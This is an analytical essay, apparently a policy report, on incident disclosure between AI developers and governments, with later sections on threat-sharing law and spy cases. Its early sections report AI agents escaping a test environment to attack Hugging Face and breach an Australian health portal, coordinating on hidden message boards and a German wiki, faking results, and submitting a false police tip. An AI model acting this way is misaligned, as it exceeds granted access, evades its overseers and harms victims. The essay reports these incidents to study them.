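Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software normally send the owner a private note and offer to help fix it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets the company's rules for such notes. The Medicare email took much the same form, though it isn't publicly known whether its writers were following the policy. That form suits reports of a flaw, but a company whose agent has already used a flaw to enter a system has more urgent news, and an employee sorting through tip-offs could easily miss the difference.

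The email was also wrong about what the agent had taken. In it, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys, but its account of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Australian officials had already repeated the email's statement in a briefing paper sent to Gallagher's office on 18 September, which rated the incident as low impact. The email also shaped what Services Australia's staff looked for, because they were checking their own logs to make sure that the agent had done no more than OpenAI had described.

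Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that he did not believe AI had helped to write the email, and offered to check. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI, Avustralya hükümetine yapay zeka tarafından hacklediğini bildiren maili yapay zeka ile*, a Turkish report on the Guardian's findings, OpenAI's security and legal teams used AI for some of the wording and formatting, and people reviewed and sent the final text. This shows that a senior executive's testimony about a notification can be mistaken even on a simple point, though it matters little for the delay.

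Services Australia staff checked the inbox once a day, but that does not fully explain the 36-hour delay, because an email that arrives before 3 am should normally be seen in the same day's check. No Australian agency had noticed the breach in the twelve weeks before OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its systems had missed what may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

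### OpenAI's reasons and the government's complaints

OpenAI has consistently explained the delay by saying it wanted to be sure of the facts. In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, the company apologised for both the breach and its response. It had meant to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Kwon repeated this at the inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed with a suggestion that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

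The four weeks of checking do not seem to have helped much. There was the mistake about credentials, and Gallagher said that officials could not be sure what the agent had done until OpenAI's security staff briefed them on 22 September, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). If OpenAI had emailed in mid-August to say only that an agent had entered the portal and that it was still investigating, Services Australia could have closed the portal nearly a month earlier.

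Albanese complained about the delay and the use of a generic address. He raised the matter by phone with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, before announcing the breach on 24 September. Bot Mutiny reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, was also aggrieved because Altman had not mentioned the breach when they met earlier in September. OpenAI's security team had known for weeks by then, but it isn't clear whether Altman knew.

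Ministers gave the public a more reassuring account than OpenAI did a few days later. On 24 September Marles said the agents' dealings with three other official websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In its statement of 28 September, OpenAI said agents had tried and failed to get round access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At the Victorian health department, agents had retrieved reporting settings and survey totals, and OpenAI said it was unclear how far those should have been open to them. No individual medical records were involved in either case. The ministers may not yet have had those details, or may have thought them unimportant.

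Officials had rated the breach as low impact, so word of it moved at the usual pace for such incidents, through routine meetings and written clearances. Nothing in the tabled timeline suggests that they tried to keep it from the prime minister. On the Saturday afternoon, somebody in Gallagher's office texted McDonald to ask whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, and suggested getting in touch "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute might have been best placed to advise on a misbehaving agent, but McDonald replied that the agency had not involved it, because his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the incident.

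OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated, according to The Straits Times. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search for such incidents, using about 7,000 dedicated processors to go through some 50 petabytes of data. At that scale, how soon a developer discovers what its agents have done depends partly on how much computing power it is willing to use. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering as part of AI safety legislation planned for 2027.

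### Hugging Face told the FBI first

In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which runs an online library of AI models and datasets. The main attack ran from 8 to 13 July. OpenAI began reviewing its old test runs only because someone else had caught its agents.

Hugging Face detected the intruder and reported it to the FBI without knowing whose it was. In a joint letter to Altman on 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general pointed out that OpenAI identified the agents as its own only after that report.

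Forlini (2026) describes the next few days in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. An internal alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July. On 20 July the company found evidence that its agents were responsible, and on 21 July it said so publicly.

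OpenAI went from evidence to publication in one day, which is very fast, by publishing an incomplete account. Its first statement called the findings preliminary and promised more when the investigation was finished. OpenAI could have done the same for Australia three weeks later. It may have moved faster in the first case because Hugging Face had already announced an attack and had the FBI looking for a culprit, so OpenAI's role would probably have come out anyway. In August, nobody in Australia knew there was anything to look for. This is a guess based on only two cases, but if it is right, developers will be quickest to report the incidents that governments were most likely to hear about from someone else.

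The one-day figure also depends on which date counts as discovery. Agents first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May. The company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the tests continued both times. OpenAI took 55 days from the first crossing, or 23 days from the first alert, to recognise what was happening. It has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. Receiving an alert is not the same as understanding it, but OpenAI bears some responsibility for not knowing sooner because it let the tests continue after two alerts.

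### What officials said was missing

The dates of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July appear in a 2 September letter to OpenAI from Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, who took them from reports that OpenAI and outside investigators published on 26 August. Casar had first sent OpenAI a list of questions on 10 August, and the company replied on 31 August, mostly by pointing to documents that were already public. The September letter called the reply insufficient and listed what Casar still did not know (Casar, 2026).

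He asked, among other things, whether OpenAI had shared anything about the incident with law enforcement or any other government agency. The company did not name any agency in its reply. It may have called the FBI on 20 July and not wanted to say so, or it may have thought a public statement was enough. Without an answer, outsiders cannot calculate how long OpenAI took to notify the government, if it did, of the best-documented AI agent incident in the United States.

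Casar also asked how many times in the past year a model inside the company had acted outside its permitted limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. A government would need both numbers to judge whether the Hugging Face attack was typical. He asked what had happened to the credentials and data the agents took, and about reports that monitoring had been disconnected during earlier tests. He also complained that the attack was far larger than OpenAI had first suggested. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, and some 700 of them took part in the attack.

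The state attorneys general had even less information, even though they would decide whether to sue. Their letter relies on news reports, blog posts and Hugging Face's technical account. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, including all those on when it learned of the intrusion, and to protect any employee who reported wrongdoing. They also asked the company to stop running such tests until it could show that the tests were under control.

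Alabama went further than a letter from a member of Congress and issued a subpoena, which a company cannot answer with links alone. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* ordered OpenAI to produce its documents on the discovery of the intrusion, name every employee who had raised concerns about the safety of model testing, and hand over records of any other unauthorised intrusion by its agents. The subpoena is based on a consumer-protection statute, so the state must fit questions about a runaway cyber-attack into a law on deceptive trade practices.

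### The terms of the outside audit

OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its premises for six days. Two were from METR, a non-profit evaluator whose main technical contact at OpenAI was later dismissed, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their work. METR thanked OpenAI and called the arrangement an excellent precedent.

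The dispute is over who set the limits on the investigation. In a summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) noted that OpenAI had set 7 to 13 July as the period in scope for the incident. Casar described the arrangement as six days of supervised access for hand-picked investigators. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal also wrote to Altman, citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms, and asked whether the company had refused the investigators anything they requested (Blumenthal, 2026).

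Casar's letter gives the dates as 26 June to 13 July, while Blumenthal's gives a single week. Both have some basis, because the investigators listed the longer period as their overall scope but the transcripts concentrated on the week of the attack.

The investigators were studying how the agents behaved, and a narrow window is reasonable for that. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they marked. The window is much less useful for finding out what the company knew and when. Even the longer period excludes the first boundary crossing on 26 May, the earliest message boards and everything after 13 July, including the week in which OpenAI worked out that it was responsible. Nobody has published a comparable independent study of how the company handled the alarms.

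METR has since urged developers to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review deep investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

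### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

When Casar was writing his second letter, OpenAI knew about another episode relevant to his questions. Its agents had been leaving messages for one another on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and found roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Blumenthal put the number at nearly 20,000. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

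How long OpenAI had known is disputed. Reuters reported that its leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. By Blumenthal's summary, the researchers suggested that the company had become aware by June and taken steps to cut off its agents' access. If they are right, OpenAI knew at least 66 days before the public did.

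The silence looks worse because Casar had asked OpenAI how often its models had reached the internet without permission during training and testing. In a footnote to its reply of 31 August, the company mentioned earlier activities in May and June but did not describe or count them. These may well have included the wiki incident, which the public learned about four days later from volunteers who had been reading an abandoned website.

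It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI told the German authorities, or any others, about the wiki before the researchers published. OpenAI could argue that the wiki did not meet anyone's definition of a reportable incident, since no one is known to have lost money or personal data. The company has signed the European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web judged that a wiki full of agents' messages does not fit cleanly into either category. Still, a government would probably want to know when hundreds or thousands of agents are coordinating out of their developer's sight, before it leads to an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

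### OpenAI's disclosure framework

In response to the wiki report, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing how its systems misbehave and promised a framework within weeks. It had announced one by 18 September. The framework covers tracking, investigating and disclosing what the company calls misalignment, including cases where models act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. The company disclosed six new incidents at about the same time.

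OpenAI committed to making incidents public within six business days if they are "ready for disclosure" and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. These deadlines come from an email in which an employee in Gallagher's office summarised news reports on the morning of 18 September, so the framework itself may contain conditions that the email leaves out. The employee mentioned no deadline for incidents that need a major investigation.

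The Medicare breach gives a rough idea of what the deadlines might achieve. Counting from 12 August, six business days would have ended on 20 August and twelve on 28 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 13 days after the later date. The framework did not exist yet, so the company broke no promise of its own. Even under the new rules, it might not have missed a deadline, because an incident it is still investigating may not count as ready, and OpenAI decides when it is. OpenAI says it was still checking the facts during those four weeks.

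The deadlines also concern publication, which is different from telling a victim or a government. An affected agency may need a private warning within hours, then several weeks of public silence while it repairs its systems. Gallagher's office worried about this. The employee wanted to know whether the Medicare breach fell into either track, and McDonald wrote that he would try to get OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without the agency's consent. The government's attempt to delay publication was compatible with its criticism soon afterwards that OpenAI had been slow, since officials were complaining that they had not been told and also wanted time before the public was. Kwon later promised to notify affected parties immediately, which, at least on paper, fills part of the framework's gap on private notification.

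### Anthropic's false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic also testified in Sydney on 6 October. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company had looked for unauthorised activity by its agents on Australian government systems and found none. He said that if it did find any, it would tell the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner".

Three days later, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one case, in July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably took up little of anyone's time. The police learned of the incident about two months after it happened and called the delay unacceptable.

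The two months include both the time Anthropic took to discover the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. The standard that Orr had described to the Australians starts at discovery, so the two months do not show whether Anthropic broke it. Because that standard sets no deadline for discovery, a report can come months late without breaking it if nobody is reading the logs. Philadelphia's police, like Services Australia, had the evidence in their own system the whole time but had no reason to think that an AI company had put it there.

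### Where the records run out

These cases are easier to date than the thefts and recordings by human insiders, mostly because machines logged the agents' actions and the victims were willing to talk. In Australia, a senator asked for the papers and a minister released them. The low stakes helped. Marles described the Medicare information as not particularly sensitive, and the government has since made it public. If an agent had entered a defence ministry's network, the emails would probably be classified, and the public might never learn of the breach.

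For most of the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI has contacted, only OpenAI and the organisation know when it made contact and what it said. Many are presumably private firms, which don't answer to a parliament. The delay before they were told may have been shorter than it was for Services Australia, especially if OpenAI contacted them after the scandal in Canberra, or much longer, because OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025.

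The nine days the report took to reach the prime minister's office are also weak evidence of how Australia would handle something worse. Officials moved slowly on an incident that they had rated as low impact and that OpenAI had described as a flaw in a statistics page. If someone had opened it, an email about stolen patient records might have reached Albanese the same afternoon.

OpenAI appears most often in the record, partly because its agents did the most conspicuous damage and partly because it then searched harder for incidents than it had before. Anthropic has also searched. A developer that has not reviewed its past logs will have fewer incidents on record, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether a short record reflects better-behaved agents or a lack of searching.

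The Australian papers record the government's nine days almost hour by hour, but they contain only OpenAI's own explanation of the 29 days when the company knew and the government did not. Alabama's subpoena, which demands records of any other intrusion by OpenAI's agents, is broad enough to cover the company's internal emails from those weeks.

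## What governments tell AI developers about threats

Most of the cases so far show what companies told governments. Governments' warnings to companies leave fewer traces, because a warning that works may prevent the incident whose date a court or newspaper would have recorded. The public evidence consists mainly of orders, statutes and testimony to Congress. Nearly all of it is American, and it shows much more about what officials have promised than about what they have done.

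### From an informant to a company's security team

Suppose an informant in a foreign ministry tells a US intelligence service that the ministry is paying an engineer at a large American AI developer to copy training code. The developer could suspend the engineer's access within an hour of hearing this, but it may not hear for weeks.

Collecting the intelligence takes some of that time. The informant has to wait for a safe moment to pass the news on, and may have overheard only part of it. An analyst then has to see why it matters, and one who has followed the ministry for years may not know which team at the developer trains the models.

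The service then has to decide whether to warn the company. A 2015 US intelligence directive requires agencies that learn of an intent to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone to warn that person, but it does not cover theft. A warning could lead the ministry to the informant. The FBI may also prefer to watch the engineer for a while to find out who is handing over the money. That would strengthen the case but give the engineer more time with the code.

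If the service decides to tell the company, its officers first remove whatever could expose the informant. They often write the shareable part of a report below a "tear line", in words that give no hint of how the service knows. This can remove the fact the company needs most. If only five officials in the ministry know about the engineer, the engineer's name alone could give the informant away. If the report came from an ally, the ally normally has to agree to the wording too.

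Finally, officials deliver the warning, either in a classified briefing to employees with security clearances or in an unclassified notice that anyone may read. The invented report might end up in these three versions:

| Who reads it | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Officers inside the service | The ministry is paying an engineer in the team that trains the developer's next model, through a relative's company, and expects the code in July |
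| Cleared staff at the developer | A foreign state has a paid contact in the team that trains the next model and expects code this summer |
| Security staff at every AI company | Foreign states are trying to recruit technical staff at AI companies |

The last version is accurate but nearly useless, because any competent security chief already assumes it. With the middle version, the developer can check one team's downloads, but the cleared employee who hears it isn't allowed to repeat it to colleagues without clearances. Those colleagues may include the team's manager and the analyst who reads the access logs.

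Large developers probably have some staff with security clearances by now. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. But the people who work on those contracts may not be the ones who guard the research code.

Governments can share warnings about hacking faster than warnings about people, because warnings about hacking are less likely to reveal their source. Many organisations could have noticed the internet address of a hostile server, but a report that a particular engineer took money usually has very few possible sources.

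### The partnerships due by October

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy on AI for the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. It also gave the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI.

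These partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence and helping to vet personnel. Both would help against insider threats, since a vetting officer can check job applicants against records that no company can see, and an intelligence officer can tell a company that a foreign state has approached one of its staff. But the clause also lists joint security exercises, research and help with protecting data centres, and agencies could satisfy it with those activities alone, without passing on any warnings. It sets no time limit for telling a company about a threat. The memorandum also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer could not rely on it to sue an agency that failed to warn it.

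The clause does not name the FBI, although OpenAI and Google turned to the bureau when they suspected their own engineers. The omission does not exclude the FBI, because the Director of National Intelligence oversees its intelligence work. But the clause gives no new instructions to FBI agents who already know a developer's security chief.

Trump also told the intelligence director to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States. This differs from finding out which foreign services are trying to get into American companies, though the same sources may know about both. The clause provides for sharing the findings with allies and partners, "as appropriate", but does not mention developers.

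Another part of the memorandum could make warnings depend on a company's standing with the administration. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, for example on who may restrict the military's use of a model. An agency head can grant an exception of up to a year for certain reasons, including threat-intelligence sharing. Officials can therefore keep communicating with such a company about threats, but someone has to request the exception and report it to the White House.

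The memorandum does not require the agencies to announce the partnerships, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they met the October deadline. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by 3 September. The public text defines "AI incident response" but never uses the phrase. The annex may use it, or the definition may be left over from a deleted passage.

The published promises could therefore overstate or understate how much agencies tell developers. Agencies did not need a presidential memorandum to brief a developer, and they may have been doing it quietly for years. They could also sign a partnership with every developer and still withhold the most important reports. Finding out would require comparing when an agency first knew of a threat with when the company heard about it. An inspector general with the right clearances could do that and publish the delays without revealing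 what the reports said.

### A clearinghouse for software flaws

Three days before the memorandum, Trump had signed an executive order with a firmer deadline. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House launched the clearinghouse as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, which was twelve days late but still quick for a new government body.

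GOLD EAGLE coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that let an attacker in. It also checks that they are real and helps distribute the fixes. The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) says that participation is voluntary and brings no duty to report anything, and predicts an early emphasis on banks. In its announcement, reposted by EIN Presswire as *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the White House also promised defenders "actionable threat and remediation information", which is broader than anything the order calls for.

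A clearinghouse that passes on fixes for software flaws could help an AI developer in cases like Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, which began with a flaw in forum software. If someone else had found that flaw earlier, the clearinghouse could have passed the fix on to OpenAI. It has no evident role when the threat is a bribed engineer.

Companies also had reason to hesitate before sharing information. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run GOLD EAGLE from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Anthropic had nonetheless promised federal officials advance access to its own threat intelligence, so at least some of the early information was due to go from a developer to the government.

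The same order has the National Security Agency use classified tests to judge how good new models are at hacking. Officials are to share those assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn only part of what the government found about its model. Developers can also volunteer to lend the government an unreleased model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. A government employee or contractor could leak the model during the loan. The order requires protection against insider risk, but its public text sets no deadline for the agency to tell the developer about such a leak.

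### A strike force and a task force

In 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop foreign states from acquiring advanced American technology. It brought together the FBI, customs investigators and federal prosecutors' offices in 12 metropolitan regions, according to STL.News' *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*, a repost of the official announcement. Its tasks included building partnerships with private companies and using intelligence from all sources to develop cases. The strike force, since disbanded, brought the case against Linwei Ding.

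The Justice Department announced a different body, the Super Intelligence Task Force, on 5 November 2026. Its name follows a 29 September order in which Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its six functions, which include organising the department's AI cases, sorting out overlaps between investigations, recommending priorities and writing guidance for prosecutors, but not warning companies.

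The task force could still help produce warnings. When it asks, prosecutors should notify it as they open an AI-related investigation and again before they file charges, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. If prosecutors in Seattle and San Francisco were each investigating an engineer whom the same foreign recruiter had approached, an official who saw both files might realise that a third company should hear about the recruiter. Nobody has told that official to warn the company, but before the task force existed, there may have been no one in a position to think of it.

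The new body differs from the strike force it replaces. The Commerce Department, which enforces export controls and helped to lead the strike force, has no seat on it. Its remit is also wider, covering fraud, civil lawsuits and guidance on whether companies' compliance programmes are adequate. One of the officials in charge said their department planned to press companies to keep internal safeguards on how their systems behave. A developer whose agent has broken into somebody's website may be less frank with a department that also assesses its safeguards, which would leave officials with less information for warning others.

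The task force is the Justice Department's main contact with the larger Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. That group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role, and its review should cover how companies and agencies report AI-related breaches, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Its report is due around the end of January 2027.

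### The 2015 Act and its expiry dates

GOLD EAGLE and much other American threat-sharing rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act mainly protects companies that share. Suppose a developer finds malware on its network and sends the government and two competitors a copy, along with the log entries that revealed it. Without the Act, a customer whose details appear in the logs might sue. A regulator might ask why competitors were exchanging information, a journalist might request the material under freedom-of-information law, and an opponent in a later lawsuit might argue that the developer had given up legal privilege over it. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that the Act guards against all of these. The Act also limits how agencies can use the material, but it lets them use it to prosecute espionage and the theft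 of trade secrets.

The protection applies to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", meaning technical information such as a malicious address or a way to block an attack. OpenAI probably could not have relied on this protection when it called the FBI about a recorder behind a television. A suspicion about a colleague who keeps meeting a foreign diplomat would not obviously qualify either.

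The Act calls for procedures to share classified indicators with cleared companies and declassified ones more widely. Agencies hardly need immunity from lawsuits to warn a company, but the immunity the Act gives companies affects those warnings indirectly, because much of what the government can tell the second victim of an attack comes from the first. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes Tatyana Bolton, who directs a coalition of industrial cybersecurity companies, making this point in a statement after attacks on water systems in July 2026. If the first company's lawyers tell it to stay silent, CISA and the FBI may have nothing to pass on.

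Congress originally gave the Act ten years and has since extended it a few months at a time. It expired on 30 September 2025 and was restored six weeks later. It lapsed again at the end of January 2026, until Trump signed another extension on 3 February. That extension applies retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Backdating helps a company that risked sharing information during a gap, but it comes too late for one whose lawyers had already refused to allow it.

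As of 5 December 2026, the Act is in force until 11 December under its latest extension. Section 1706 of the House of Representatives' annual defence bill would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The section would also require the government to maintain the ability to share indicators in real time, subject to the rules on classified information. That could help the government distribute malicious addresses faster, but removing sources and methods would still take as long as it does now.

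By early November the Senate had not begun to debate its version of the defence bill, and Senator Rand Paul, whose committee handles the Act, had been holding up a long renewal over free speech. Another short extension may be more likely. The last three were all part of government funding bills, and Congress needs to pass another funding bill by the same date, 11 December, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

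It is unclear how much the lapses have slowed sharing. Industry groups told House leaders in July that the administration regarded GOLD EAGLE as dependent on the Act's protections. The groups want a long renewal, so they have an incentive to stress the danger. But if a company's lawyer even suspects that sharing has become riskier, that can add a week of internal review or lead the company to remove the most informative parts of a report.

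### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

AI companies also warn one another. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, and all six have joined its voluntary information-sharing agreement. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told a House subcommittee in June that the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities that are specific to the most advanced models (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

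The companies deal with the government separately, many through their own voluntary links, including to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. If an official warns Anthropic about an attacker, Google does not automatically get the warning. Anthropic could pass on an unclassified warning through the Forum if the official agreed, but not a classified one. A developer outside the Forum, such as xAI, would need to hear some other way.

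Meserole's description leaves open whether members can use the channel to warn one another about people. If prosecutors are right about what happened after Google flagged Samaneh Ghandali in 2023, the employer that most needed a warning was the chip designer where her husband worked. But warning competitors about a suspected employee could damage an innocent person's career and get the company sued.

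Even for technical threats, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law. He also wanted companies to know when the public could obtain information they had volunteered to an agency. He made this request while the 2015 Act was in force, which suggests its protections did not resolve these questions for AI companies. Some of what they want to share, such as a model's unexpected skill at something dangerous, is not obviously a cyber threat indicator.

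Other industries pool warnings through information sharing and analysis centres, which collect reports from members and send out alerts. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one devoted to AI. Meserole advised Congress to build on existing channels before creating new institutions, because trust takes time. His members would naturally prefer arrangements they already control, but OpenAI's email to an Australian tip-off inbox supports his argument, since it is easier to reach the right person when something happens if you have spoken before.

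### Distillation as a test of both directions

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. They worry that a competitor will sign up as a customer, ask their best model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. Such competitors are outsiders with accounts, so this is not an insider case in the usual sense. But governments and developers have both discussed it in public, which makes it easier to see what each could tell the other.

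The companies found distillation by Chinese firms before the government did. Helen Toner, who heads a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported it in recent months (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). In the most detailed report, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, working through more than 24,000 accounts.

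That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which might not look odd for a business customer. Anthropic had to connect thousands of accounts before it could see the pattern. An intelligence agency might know that a reseller in a third country is a front, or that a state body is paying for the questions, without having seen any of them. If the agency passed on the reseller's name, Anthropic could close the accounts the same day, and the name might reveal less about the agency's sources than a report on a bribed engineer would.

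OpenAI set out its case in a letter to the House committee on competition with China, while Google and Anthropic published theirs. Members of Congress can hold hearings and change the law, but they do not run informants. If the letter was OpenAI's first report to any government body, its recipients could make the problem a political priority but do little about a particular account.

The companies succeeded in that respect. Toner had recommended sharing threat intelligence, arguing that it would also help against other threats. Six weeks after she testified, NSPM-11 named "malicious distillation attacks" as a reason for the new partnerships, the only specific threat to developers that the partnership clause mentions. However, the public commitment is to build partnerships that may share intelligence, and it gives no example of a warning that reached a developer.

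A warning to one company would also have limited value, because a customer whom Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI or Google next. The three would have to coordinate on whom to refuse, and an agreement among competitors not to serve certain customers raises antitrust concerns. Toner describes distillation as a breach of the companies' terms of service. Evidence of such a breach may not count as a cyber threat indicator, so the companies could not be sure that the 2015 Act would cover them.

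Experts disagree about how much attention the government should give distillation. Meserole told Congress that no effort to secure critical infrastructure would work without tackling it, partly because copied models lose their safeguards. Toner thought distillation gave Chinese developers some help but was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and she warned against focusing on it at the expense of hacking and insiders. Her priorities seem right for anyone worried about theft, because a thief who copies the weights gets the model itself, while a distiller gets answers that help train another model. Distillation may have become prominent because companies can count it and discuss it without admitting a security breach.

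### Britain's named alerts

British agencies sometimes avoid the problem of clearances by issuing specific, unclassified warnings. In November 2025 MI5 sent members of Parliament and their staff an alert naming two LinkedIn profiles of supposed headhunters, which it said China's Ministry of State Security was using to make contacts. China denied it. Anyone who had heard from either headhunter could recognise the name and report the contact. But whoever ran the profiles learned the same day that MI5 had found them, so MI5 presumably picked two that it was willing to lose track of. The same kind of alert would suit an AI developer whose engineers hear from recruiters every week.

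For technical threats, the National Cyber Security Centre runs a free service called Early Warning. Organisations register their internet addresses, and the centre notifies them when it sees signs that someone has broken in or is about to. A developer could learn this way, without a meeting, that one of its servers was in contact with a known attacker.

Neither method would do much for a developer with a bribed engineer, because MI5 would still have to protect whoever had told it.

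## How allied governments share and withhold spy cases

Most publicly known AI incidents involve one company and one government. When a spy works in one country on another country's secrets, each government knows some of the facts and has to decide what to tell the other. The best evidence on those decisions is old, because archives usually release counter-espionage files only after decades. Two British-American cases from 1949 to 1951 are especially useful because the two countries had fought a war together and were sharing intercepted messages under the 1946 UKUSA agreement. If they withheld spy cases from each other, looser allies probably withhold more.

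### Klaus Fuchs and the FBI's 116-day wait

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined Britain's atomic bomb project in 1941 and the American one in 1943. After the war he led theoretical physics at Harwell, the British nuclear research centre. He gave the Soviet Union secrets from all three jobs. *Who is trying to keep what secret from whom and why?* (Goodman, 2005) uses the case to study relations between MI5 and the FBI. The answer to the question in the title changes at each stage of the case.

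At first the American and British governments shared the important evidence. Their codebreakers had been decrypting wartime Soviet telegrams under an American programme called Venona, and by September 1949 the telegrams pointed to Fuchs. Historians still disagree about which side supplied the decisive proof.

Both governments wanted to keep Venona secret, which made it hard to use the telegrams in court, so MI5 needed a confession. Fuchs denied everything when an MI5 officer questioned him in December, then confessed on 24 January 1950, about four months after the decrypts had implicated him. According to Williams in *The Fuchs Case*, the authorities hid from the public, among other things, how they had found him.

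Police arrested Fuchs on 2 February, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison on 1 March. The FBI had reason to find out who had collected his material in America, but its agents did not question him until 20 May, 116 days after he confessed. Robert Lamphere, who supervised many of the bureau's spy cases, recalls the interrogation in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert Lamphere’s Interview*.

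The trial could justify the first 36 of those days, since the prosecution rested on the confession and questioning by foreign agents might have undermined the case. The other 80 days came after the conviction. Some of that delay may have come from allowing time for an appeal and deciding whether to let foreign police into a British prison. MI5 could also pass on what Fuchs had told its own officers, so the FBI may have received information from his confession during the 116 days it waited to question him itself.

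The FBI's wait to speak to Fuchs mattered because his statements helped implicate Harry Gold, his American courier, who became a key witness in the trials of other atomic spies. Anyone in Gold's network who read about Fuchs's arrest in February had more than three months to destroy papers or leave before the FBI first spoke to him.

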